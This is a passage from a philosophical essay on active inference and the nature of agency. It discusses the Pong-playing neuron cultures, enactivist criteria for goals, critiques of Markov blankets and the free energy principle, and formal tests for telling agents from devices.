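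But one of these priors makes the prior probability of an action proportional to $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the states the action might lead to. In the cold room, this gives the weak heater a probability of 0.42, staying put 0.31 and the strong heater 0.27, before the agent considers any preference for warmth. The weak heater is the most probable because its result is the most uncertain. A creature could survive without this belief, so the belief doesn't follow from the creature's existence.

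Later papers have added to the construction. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) points out that the proof gives no procedure for finding the minimum, and supplies one. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that the epistemic priors still allow optimistic inference, and that proper planning needs a further correction that penalises the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. They also rewrite the epistemic priors as corrections to the free energy, and say that the choice of corrections is all that is specific to active inference. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds another prior that rewards learning how states follow one another.

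These results help people who build such agents, since they let one method of inference handle both perception and planning. But they don't show that every system that minimises free energy must plan. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) says that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy", which makes the third step an assumption about certain systems. It may be a good assumption, since the simulated rat stopped visiting the cue once it knew where the reward was, as the assumption predicts, and real animals may do the same. But the assumption needs evidence from each kind of system, which the first step of Friston's argument can't provide.

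### Neurons that play Pong

In the best-known attempt to find such evidence, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simulation of the arcade game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, gives a figure of about a million cells per chip.

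Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture through the place and rate of stimulation. The researchers defined other areas of the chip as motor regions, and activity there moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable pulse for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. There was no other reward. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should learn to avoid missing.

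They compared five groups over 399 sessions:

| Group | What controlled the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures that received the ball's position | 101 |
| Human neurons | 11 cultures that received the ball's position | 138 |
| Rest | 20 cultures that received no sensory information | 42 |
| No cells | 6 chips with only the growth medium | 80 |
| Simulation | Random noise | 38 |

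The experiment compared the average length of a rally in the first five minutes with that in the last fifteen. Only the mouse and human cultures that could sense the ball improved significantly. The human cultures began significantly worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the simulation, which accounts for part of their improvement. But by the end both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group, and the human cultures' rallies were slightly longer than the mouse cultures', so a poor start can't explain the whole effect. We also can't infer much from statistical significance about how well the cultures played, and the 239 sessions with sensory input came from only 20 cultures.

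Further experiments used silence as the feedback in one condition and gave no feedback in another. Kagan and colleagues concluded that structured feedback was important for learning. This fits their prediction, and deriving the training method from a theory is a real achievement. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* treats the result as evidence that, at least in neural tissue, minimising free energy leads to active inference.

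The neuron culture's improvement at *Pong* is weak evidence that it models what it could do, because a much simpler mechanism would produce the same improvement. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine from the 1940s, changed its own connections at random whenever its readings left a set range, and stopped when they stayed inside it. Corcoran and colleagues compare their bacterium-like creature to it. In a culture, four seconds of noise after a miss might disrupt the pattern of activity that led to it, while a hit left the pattern largely intact. Patterns that led to hits would then last longer, and the culture would get better at *Pong* without representing what would happen if the paddle went the other way.

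Kagan and colleagues describe the cultures as sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers understand sentience as the capacity to feel, and in 2023 Fuat Balci and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal to calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. The claim is modest under Kagan and colleagues' definition. Corcoran and colleagues' second creature, with its molecular clock, would arguably meet that definition even though it doesn't compare actions.

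Later work with the same system has mostly addressed other questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from reward, to see how much experience each needs. A culture could learn from very little experience without modelling alternative actions.

### Whether behaviour can reveal the actions not taken

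Any finite record of behaviour can be reproduced exactly by a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston distinguishes planning from following a rule that prescribes the best action in each state, and says that such rules can describe the behaviour of *E. coli* and pigeons. But the form of the rule doesn't show whether an agent plans. In the maze where moves could fail at random, the agents that did best also had a rule that assigned an action to each situation, and they had worked it out by modelling the future. An observer could not have told their rule from an inherited one until something in the maze changed.

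The best behavioural test is therefore to change something and see how behaviour adjusts. Psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it in a place with no lever. If the rat presses less as soon as it is back at the lever, it has combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings the food and that the food is now unpleasant. A rule such as "press when you see the lever" would change only after the rat had pressed and got the unpleasant food. An experimenter could try something similar with the cultures by pairing the pulse that follows a hit with unpredictable stimulation while the game is off. If a culture represented what hitting the ball leads to, it should avoid the ball from the first rally. A homeostat would reach a new pattern only by trial and error, through further hits and misses.

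A positive result would make it more likely that the system models consequences, though a rule with an added clause could also explain the result. Examining the system's internal workings can provide stronger evidence. In a simulated agent, researchers can read the forecast for each policy, including those the agent rejects. In a cell culture or an animal, they would have to find activity that stands for a movement the system will not make, show that it occurs before the choice, and show that disturbing it changes what the system does.

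## The view that goals must come from a system's need to maintain itself

Even if an experimenter found forecasts of rejected actions inside a system, along with preferences among their outcomes, an enactivist could still deny that the system has goals of its own. *Enactivism*, which goes back to the biologist Francisco Varela, is the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium that finds no sugar starves, so enactivists conclude that sugar matters to it. The agent in the cold room can fail to get warm on every trial and its program will run exactly as before, so they conclude that warmth matters only to the modeller who typed 0.9 into C.

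### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a definition. They started from the ordinary thought that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm, and derived three conditions from it.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need one, because it makes the membrane that encloses it. More generally, Barandiaran and his co-authors look for a network in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down outside the network.

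*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system itself shapes how it and its environment affect each other. It can't be a matter of supplying the energy, because a gliding bird gets nearly all of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence also fail. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance govern a dive off a cliff in the same way as a fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as the power to change the conditions of the interaction:

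$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad\frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad\Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

The agent's state $S$ and the environment's state $E$ influence each other under a set of conditions $Q$. For some period $T$, the agent changes one of those conditions, $p$. The diver does this by pushing off from the ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard that it generates. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they don't succeed or fail by any standard that the patient generates, so they are not actions.

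The first five rows of this table are Barandiaran and colleagues' own cases, and the last applies their conditions to the cold room:

| System | Individual? | Shapes the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
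| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent in the cold room | No | Yes, formally | No | No |

The agent in the cold room consists of four arrays and some arithmetic, and the modeller decides where the agent ends and the room begins. Getting warm does not help keep the arrays in existence. The simulated agent that Mann and colleagues built comes a little closer to maintaining itself, since it dies if its temperature drifts too far, but dying here only means that a line of code ends the run.

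The agent does best on the asymmetry condition, because it can change how the room affects it by switching on a heater. But it meets this condition only formally, since asymmetry presupposes an individual.

It fails outright on norms. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises "an externally fixed function" is not a model of agency. If the modeller swapped the two numbers in C, the agent would seek cold just as efficiently, and nothing else about it would change. By contrast, a bacterium that swam away from its food would soon die. Letting the agent learn C doesn't solve the problem. The agent on the frozen lake that came to prefer the hole formed this preference itself, but neither the hole nor the frisbee affected its survival.

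### Reading the priors as the agent's own norms

Some philosophers think active inference can express such norms if its priors are read in the right way. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, takes the "I can" from the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who used the phrase for the body's practical grasp of what it can do. Bruineberg's main example is a person under a shower that is too hot. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is scalding, and further tests would confirm it. An honest scientist would accept the hypothesis and stop there, but the person turns the tap. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and rearranges the world until the evidence fits. On this reading, the prior is not arbitrary, because its content comes from what the body needs.

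But the body's needs don't determine most goals. A philosopher who skips dinner to finish a paper acts against those needs. Bruineberg makes this point against Anil Seth's version of the theory, which ties action to the control of quantities such as blood sugar. Bruineberg's alternative begins with Merleau-Ponty's remark that a painting in a gallery has a best viewing distance, close enough to see the detail but far enough away to see the whole. People move towards that distance without first deciding what it is, and Bruineberg calls this a tendency towards an *optimal grip*.

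The same tendency is supposed to explain skilled action. An *affordance* is a possibility for action that the environment offers an animal. If a teammate is advancing on the left, a good footballer sees a gap between two defenders as a place to run into. When the footballer's own team is defending a corner, the player doesn't feel drawn to run into the same gap immediately, but only gets ready for a counter-attack. Skill and situation together determine which affordances stand out, and Bruineberg thinks this explains purposive action without a separate goal or intention behind it.

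*Desire and motivation in predictive processing* applies this idea to desire. It uses the term *affective sense-making* for how a creature's feelings give events their significance. Because feelings alter the precision of predictions, a person with a desire experiences their surroundings as a "field of inviting affordances". For example, a bakery stands out from the rest of the street to a hungry person. The account fits actions that people perform without deliberating. It has more difficulty explaining why a person who is fasting walks past the bakery, since the bakery invites them most even though they want more to keep their fast.

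Bruineberg considers the objection that words like "skill" and "practice" reintroduce goals without acknowledging it. Bruineberg replies that they separate the question of why football has the purposes it has from the question of how a child learns to take part in it. On the second question, Bruineberg says that a learner needs priors suited to an optimal world, because the statistics of the actual world would teach the wrong expectations. Bruineberg quotes Friston and colleagues, who say that "teachers, parents and conspecifics" create such worlds. Adults do arrange drills and small pitches on which a child can succeed, but researchers also arranged a landscape in which the simulated car always rolled to its parking place. Anyone who thinks outside help disqualifies the car's goal has to explain why it doesn't disqualify the child's.

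### A body that rebuilds itself

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that goals come from a living body's need to keep remaking itself, and that active inference cannot capture this need. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and adjusts supply to hold the lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre partly depends on its own success, because its backup generators would run out in a long blackout. But its silicon and copper would survive, and it could resume work once the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are always breaking down, and only its own metabolism replaces them, so without energy the bacterium falls apart for good.

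Nave calls this kind of organisation *closure of constraints*, a term from theoretical biology. A constraint is a structure, such as a membrane or an enzyme, that channels a flow of matter or energy. The constraints form a closure if each depends on others in the system for its upkeep. Nave prefers this to the usual enactive definition, in terms of processes that sustain one another, because evaporation and rainfall also sustain one another and few people now attribute purposes to the weather. In an interview for Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave infers from this that engineers can build a machine one part at a time but could hardly build an organism that way, because its parts depend on each other from the start.

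Dried baker's yeast makes the contrast less sharp. It can sit in a packet for years with almost no metabolism and start growing again in warm water, much as the control centre restarts after a blackout. A defender of Nave's view could reply that the yeast still deteriorates slowly, and that the cells themselves made the sugars that protect them when dry. That is a good answer, but copper also corrodes, and engineers replace it, so the difference is now who repairs the parts rather than how fast they decay.

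In *A Drive to Survive*, Nave makes two objections to the free energy principle. The first is that the principle applies to any stable inanimate system, so it can't explain what is special about purposes. This objection is familiar, and a modeller can answer it by adding conditions, such as counterfactual depth. The second, which concerns the principle's mathematics, is that the principle leaves out the instability and unpredictability that distinguish living things from machines.

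### Fixed states and changing constraints

The standard derivation of the principle assumes that a system settles into a *steady state*. Its condition keeps changing, but the probability $p(x)$ of finding it in any given condition $x$ does not. In the simplest case, one can then write the system's average motion as

$$f(x)=(R-\Gamma)\,\nabla\left[-\ln p(x)\right]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the strength of the random fluctuations and $R$ describes circulation among equally probable states. The term with $\Gamma$ carries the system towards less surprising states, and this is the sense in which it "minimises surprise".

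Suppose, for example, that body temperature moves back toward 37 degrees at a rate of 0.5 degrees an hour for each degree of error. Small random disturbances then produce a bell-shaped distribution around 37. At 38 degrees, the formula correctly predicts that the temperature will tend to fall by half a degree an hour.

During an infection, the body may reset its target temperature to 39 degrees. A person at 38 degrees then shivers, and their temperature rises by half a degree an hour, whereas the old distribution predicts that it will fall. Di Paolo and other enactivists argue that adaptation always involves such changes. An organism heading for trouble avoids it by altering the constraints on its own behaviour, so the distribution used in the derivation stops applying just when the organism is acting to save itself. They think this makes the two theories incompatible, and that defenders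 could resolve the conflict only by giving up a basic assumption.

Fever alone doesn't establish this, because fevers come and go. A modeller can add the target body temperature as a second variable, and the actual and target temperatures together may then have a steady distribution, with most of the probability near 37°C and a little near 39°C. Changes that happen only once are harder to model this way. Suppose someone learns to drive at 20 and then drives on 70% of mornings. Averaged over the years from 10 to 30, the probability of driving on a given morning is 35%, which is wrong for every one of them. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, add that closure of constraints does not require an unchanging organisation. In their view, a living system's partial disorganisation allows it to reorganise in ways nobody could have specified beforehand.

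Newer formulations of the principle, such as the one in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use the probabilities of whole paths and don't need a steady state. A moth passes through each stage from egg to adult only once, but that sequence is still the probable path for a moth. This answers the objection about steady states but leaves a deeper one. The path formulation still starts from a list of variables and a rule for how they change, and enactivists say that organisms change the list. Someone who learns to drive, for example, becomes sensitive to things that played no part in their behaviour before, such as the biting point of a clutch.

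The modeller could include the clutch in the list of variables from the start and leave it unused until the first driving lesson. Barandiaran and colleagues think that some constraints can't easily be treated this way, but they concede that the modeller often decides what counts as a changed condition and what counts as just another variable. The remaining disagreement is about whether a complete list exists in advance. No biologist could write one for the future of a species, but that is better evidence that biologists' knowledge is limited than that no such list exists.

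The dispute matters less for a model of particular choices. The model of the rat in the T-maze needs only the variables relevant to 32 trials, and the fact that rats age and evolve doesn't invalidate it. The objection counts mainly against the claim that the free energy principle explains life and, with it, where goals come from. A model that takes the rat's preference for food from biology may still be right about how the rat uses that preference.

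### Who supplies the preferences

If goals had to originate inside the system that pursues them, people would have very few, because most human goals come from evolution and upbringing. Gómez-Sena (2026) argues that predictive theories leave out this history, since they explain how an organism weighs expectation against evidence but not why certain outcomes count as good for it.

Enactivists don't have to require goals to originate inside the system. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social norms can come from outside, provided that the individual takes them on, acts by them, and is affected by success or failure. Refusing to shake someone's hand harms nobody's metabolism, but it can change a person's social standing. By this criterion, the trouble with C is that nothing about the agent depends on whether C is satisfied, not that a modeller wrote it. A bacterium assembled by a chemist,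 molecule by molecule, would need sugar as much as any other. The criterion also separates the child from the car, because success or failure at football affects the child's later life, while the car has no later life to affect.

If dependence is the criterion, things other than living bodies could have goals too. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive isn't one of the three conditions, and argues that the enactive approach can make sense of agency in groups and in combinations of people and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits and patterns of brain activity might also maintain themselves. This would help explain the philosopher who skips dinner to finish a paper, since an academic way of life can depend on finishing it.

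It also makes the account much less definite. A smoking habit maintains itself each time the smoker lights up, but the smoker's body would last longer without it. Self-maintenance therefore supports both smoking and quitting, and doesn't determine which is the person's goal. Saying that hunger strikers preserve a political identity at the expense of their bodies helps only if we can tell what that identity is without relying on their refusal to eat.

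A courier can have a goal without owning it. The sender chose the address, and the courier may not care what is in the parcel, but the courier still has the goal of delivering it, and we can use that goal to predict a detour when a road is closed. An enactivist can reply that the courier adopted this goal to serve other goals, such as earning a living, whereas the agent in the cold room has no other goals that C serves. That seems right, and it is a good reason to deny that warmth matters to the agent. But C is just as useful for explaining what the agent does. It differs from the agent's forecasts, and we can use it to predict which heater the agent will choose and when it will consult a thermometer, regardless of who set C's values. Whose goal it is depends partly on what the system has at stake, and the goal's origin matters only so far as it affects those stakes.

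The source of a system's goals might still affect how it behaves. Gómez-Sena expects artificial systems with externally supplied value functions to fail in characteristic ways. For instance, if the agent in the cold room ran on a battery that could overheat, it would keep going to the heater because of C until the battery failed, whereas an overheated animal stops finding warmth pleasant. But preferences produced by natural selection can fail too. People evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and many now eat enough of it to damage their health.

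## The view that agency lies in how a system is described

A bacterium needs sugar whether or not anyone observes it, but some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that having a goal is also independent of observers. They think calling something an agent is a way of describing it, to be judged only by its usefulness. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, and it suits active inference in one respect, since the free energy principle is itself a claim about how a system can be described.

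It also makes an old complaint more serious. If one can describe everything that lasts as minimising free energy, describing something this way can't show that it is an agent. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, make this charge of triviality, citing papers that apply the free energy principle to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions. The problem is wider than active inference. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, remark that broad formal definitions of an agent tend to include thermostats and even soap bubbles. A defender can answer that the principle applies only to systems with a Markov blanket, but whether this meets the charge depends on what a blanket is and which systems have one.

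### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify probability calculations. Bruineberg and colleagues use the example of a burglar alarm to explain them. The alarm goes off when something moves in the house, and occasionally during a power surge. The movement could be a burglar or a neighbour's cat. Two neighbours have promised to telephone if they hear the alarm.

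To judge whether anything moved, it is enough to know about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. A telephone call then adds nothing. These four variables are the Markov blanket of the movement. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The power surge belongs to the blanket because it would explain the alarm without any movement. If $b$ is the blanket, $\mu$ the variables inside it and $\eta$ those outside, then

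$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

Pearl used a blanket as part of a model, but the free energy literature came to treat it as a boundary in the world. Friston's paper "Life as we know it" (2013) simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that interacted through short-range forces. A third of the particles could not exert electrochemical forces on the others. Friston recorded which particles affected which, chose the eight most tightly coupled ones as the "internal" states, and worked out their blanket. It surrounded them like a cell membrane, as one would expect when forces act only at short range. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this result depended heavily on Friston's choices. He counted electrochemical influences and ignored mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have moved the boundary.

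They attack the assumption that a model's statistics can reveal where an agent ends. Their counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can excite them. If the command is the internal state, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it belongs to the patient's blanket. Friston's scheme then counts it as one of the patient's sensory states. A modeller can remove the hammer from the blanket by adding the tendon it strikes to the model, but then the boundary between the patient and the world depends on how much detail the modeller included.

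One reply is that the blankets that matter are the ones around systems that minimise free energy, but this doesn't help if the climate is such a system. Another reply is that blankets are only useful devices in models. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this but add that a device in a model can't settle philosophical questions about boundaries. A more pessimistic commentary on their paper, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that the project of using blankets to find boundaries isn't viable if blankets are treated as mere tools.

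### From a blanket to a belief

Even a real boundary would not by itself make the states inside it look like beliefs about the states outside. The free energy principle needs a separate argument for that. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked Friston's original argument line by line in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found that the literature used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside do not affect each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent given the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

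Two systems can interact only through a boundary without being independent given the boundary's current state. Suppose two people in separate rooms communicate only by passing notes through a slot. Reading the note now in the slot doesn't make it safe to treat their thoughts as independent, because both people remember the earlier notes.

Biehl and colleagues then assumed both definitions and found a counterexample to the central lemma as literally stated. A later version of the theory added a condition on how the system's states circulate. When Biehl and colleagues combined this condition with the first definition, the sensory states no longer acted directly on the internal ones, so "sensory" is an odd name for them. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston and others have partly acknowledged these problems and now state more detailed conditions. Extra conditions may repair the argument,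 but they also reduce the number of systems it covers.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how many are left. They studied the simplest systems that could show the required behaviour, with linear equations, random noise and weak coupling between the parts. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of parameters, and only for systems without the asymmetries between perception and action that one expects in living things. The principle may therefore escape the charge of triviality because it excludes a great many systems, but it would probably exclude organisms too.

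Aguilera and colleagues also object to an assumption about averages. The argument shows that a system's average motion, for a given state of its blanket, reduces free energy. The assumption is that this also describes how the system's average state will change. But the average motion leaves out the system's history. A child on a swing passes the lowest point forwards as often as backwards, so the average velocity at that point is zero, even though the child is moving fastest there. For the linear systems they studied, they conclude that the free energy gradient gives no information about what a particular system will do.

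Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critique found an ambiguity in earlier papers, but argue that it misinterprets surprise and free energy, especially where their minima lie. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes more, calling the critics' derivations largely correct at the two points the comment discusses and agreeing that the version of the principle based on states is the wrong one for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version based on whole paths will restore the principle's power to explain. This may be right, but a conjecture is weak support for a theory of agency.

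None of this affects the agent in the cold room. Biehl and colleagues say explicitly that their criticisms do not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises expected free energy. For the same reason, the principle does not support these models, so the evidence that they tell us something about agents has to come from their own success.

### The steam engine's governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a fairly steady speed. Two balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of control without any inner representation. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) nevertheless models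 it using active inference.

In the model, the governor observes the angle of its arms, $\psi$, and makes two assumptions about it:

$$\psi=x+z\qquad x'=-\alpha(x-\psi_0)+w$$

The first is that the observed angle is a hidden state $x$ plus noise $z$. The second is that this state returns to a target angle $\psi_0$ at a rate $\alpha$, apart from some further noise $w$. For an estimate $\mu$ that has stopped changing, the free energy is, up to a constant,

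$$F=\tfrac12\left[\pi_z(\psi-\mu)^2+\pi_w\alpha^2(\mu-\psi_0)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are the precisions of the two assumptions. Suppose the target is 45 degrees, the arms are at 50 and both precisions are 1. If $\alpha$ is 10, the best estimate is 45.05 degrees. An error of 4.95 degrees remains, and the governor has to remove it by closing the valve. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the best estimate is 49.95 degrees, almost no error remains, and the governor does next to nothing. The number $\alpha$ does the same job here as the balance of precisions did in the model of the arm.

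Baltieri and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is very large. The rule for action then becomes

$$\dot a=-\sin(\psi_0)\,\frac{k}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

where $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia and $k$ is a constant of the engine. This is the equation that engineers already used for changes in the engine's speed near equilibrium.

The match is exact because the modellers chose the constants to make it so. They set the precision of the governor's observations to $k/I$, so fitting a heavier flywheel to the engine makes the model give those observations less weight, although nothing in the governor has changed. Baltieri and colleagues add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake.

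The governor's target is not much like a goal either. It depends on the load $G$ on the engine, through $\cos\psi_0=G/k$. If the load rises from $0.5k$ to $0.6k$, the angle at which the arms settle falls from 60 to 53 degrees, and the engine runs about 9% slower. An engineer would say that the governor has partly failed to hold the speed, but in the active inference model its target has changed. The target fails the test of divergence because it moves to wherever the system settles.

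*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, distinguishes being a model from having one. From an observer's point of view, the governor is a model of its environment, but it does not have one. The paper suggests that we may say a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. The engineers' equation already predicts everything the governor does, so saying that it has a model adds no new predictions. By this standard, the simulated rat in the T-maze is a better candidate for having a model.

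### Behaviour that is optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, accept that describing a system as an agent is optional, and ask when the description is consistent. They consider only the system's behaviour, which for them includes the probabilities of its next output after every possible history of inputs and outputs, even histories that never happen.

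They connect the system to an imagined world, which they call a *teleo-environment*. This world receives the system's outputs, sends back inputs, and sometimes registers a success that the system cannot see. The system's behaviour is *optimal* for this world if no other behaviour has a better chance of at least one success. We may then describe the system as if it believed it was in that world and was aiming at that success. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, so the system can have false beliefs. Researchers working on the free energy principle, by contrast, usually look for a single set of beliefs tied to the system's actual surroundings.

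A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees, and off otherwise, is optimal for many imagined worlds. In one, an inspector visits once, at a random time, and success means the room is close to 20 degrees during the visit. In another, the first departure from the thermostat's rule makes success impossible from then on. The thermostat is even optimal for a world where success never happens, because no other behaviour does better.

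That last world gives every system an interpretation, though a trivial one. Requiring a system to be *uniquely* optimal for something would not single out agents, because McGregor and colleagues prove that the uniquely optimal systems are exactly the deterministic ones. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine a world where the first departure from it makes success impossible. Random behaviour is never uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them is optimal too.

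This makes it difficult to identify agents by watching them. A brick that never moves is uniquely optimal for a world that penalises movement, whereas an active inference agent that samples its actions from the softmax is not uniquely optimal for anything. The agent in the cold room is uniquely optimal for something if it always takes its most probable action, but we can't tell what it wants from its choice of the weak heater. It might like the weak heater, or it might want as much warmth as possible and believe that the strong one is broken. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), who give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, therefore question whether we can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

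McGregor and colleagues do not think that all descriptions are equally good. It would rarely help to explain what someone does by a belief that they must do exactly that. But the framework has no measure of how good a description is, and they suspect that one might come from limits on what a system can remember or compute. Such limits change the theorem. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Without memory, the only optimal policy is to turn off at random, with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/4.

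In this framework, a system that is optimal for one imagined world now will be optimal for an updated version of that world after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it also assumes that success has not happened yet. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which the first step succeeds with a probability of 0.9. Action A then brings success only if the first step succeeded, and action B only if it failed, but the system can't tell which happened. It should choose B, because a second success adds nothing. We can then describe it as certain that it has failed, although it has probably succeeded. This belief is too pessimistic about the past, whereas Parr and Friston's agent was too optimistic about its future, but both beliefs depend on the goal.

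Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also check whether the system's internal states change as beliefs should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. (A POMDP is a standard type of decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the environment directly.) This test is stricter because a system could act well without any internal state that behaves like a belief. But McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for interpreting internal states as beliefs are fairly weak, and that a system that meets them has more than one such interpretation.

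### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and two colleagues tried to distinguish agents from devices by comparing two ways of describing a system. Described as a *device*, the system follows a table that lists an output for each input. Described as an *agent*, it has a goal, and its actions follow from that goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description, given what the system does.

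Suppose something moves around a grid of 25 squares, and from each of ten different squares its first move is directly towards the same target. If all device tables are equally likely and there are four possible moves from each square, the chance of these ten moves is about one in a million. If it is an agent and each of the 25 squares is equally likely to be its goal, the chance is at least one in 25,600, because there are never more than two equally direct moves. The ten moves are therefore at least 40 times more likely under the agent description.

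The thermostat is about as likely to be an agent as not. With two readings and two outputs, there are only four possible tables, so the right table has a prior probability of 1/4. If the possible goals are to make the room as hot as possible, as cold as possible or close to 20 degrees, the right goal has a prior probability of 1/3. Starting from even odds, the thermostat then has a 57% chance of being an agent. If we think of two more possible goals, this falls to 44%.

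A system that minimises expected free energy looks like an agent if the list of possible agents includes others of its kind. One set of preferences explains why the rat visits the cue at first and skips it later, while describing the rat as a device would require a separate entry for each history of past trials. But if every agent on the list maximised the chance of warmth, the agent in the cold room would look like a device, because it passes up the strong heater.

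McGregor and colleagues object that Orseau's approach takes the two classes for granted. By their theorem, an unrestricted class of agents includes every deterministic device, so the comparison has to rest on the prior probabilities. This seems acceptable, because a goal that spells out the right output for every input takes as long to write down as the device's table, and priors that favour shorter descriptions won't favour it over the table. Calling a system an agent then means that a goal is the shorter description of what it does, which is close to the test of added prediction. Observers may still disagree about a thermostat, where both descriptions are short, but much less about a system that reaches the same square from all over a grid.

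### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can test this by changing what a system's actions do. If someone rewires a thermostat so that "on" starts the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so it does not count as an agent. A governor also fails the test, because with its linkage reversed it would open the valve wider as the engine sped up.

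The result of the test depends on what we count as the system. The engineer who installed the thermostat would have wired it differently if its "on" signal had cooled the room, so the thermostat and the engineer together pass the test.

Whether the agent in the cold room passes depends on how it gets B, its beliefs about what its actions do. If B is fixed, the agent keeps using the weak heater after it breaks. Suppose instead that the agent learns B by counting, and that its figure of 80% for the weak heater comes from 100 trials. After four failures in a row, the figure falls to 77%. The weak heater's expected free energy is then 0.072, just above the strong heater's 0.071, so the agent switches heaters even though its preference for warmth hasn't changed.

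This criterion therefore classifies systems differently than counterfactual depth does. A planner with a fixed and mistaken model compares futures but does not adapt, whereas Ashby's homeostat would eventually adapt to crossed wires without comparing futures.

### Grading agency by empowerment

Wilson and colleagues want to grade agency in AI systems. They define an agent as something whose actions follow rationally from its beliefs and desires, in a way that an observer can trace. To measure how much agency it has, they use *empowerment*, which is the greatest amount of information that a choice of action $A_t$ can carry about the next observation $O_{t+1}$:

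$$\text{Empowerment}_t=\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;O_{t+1})$$

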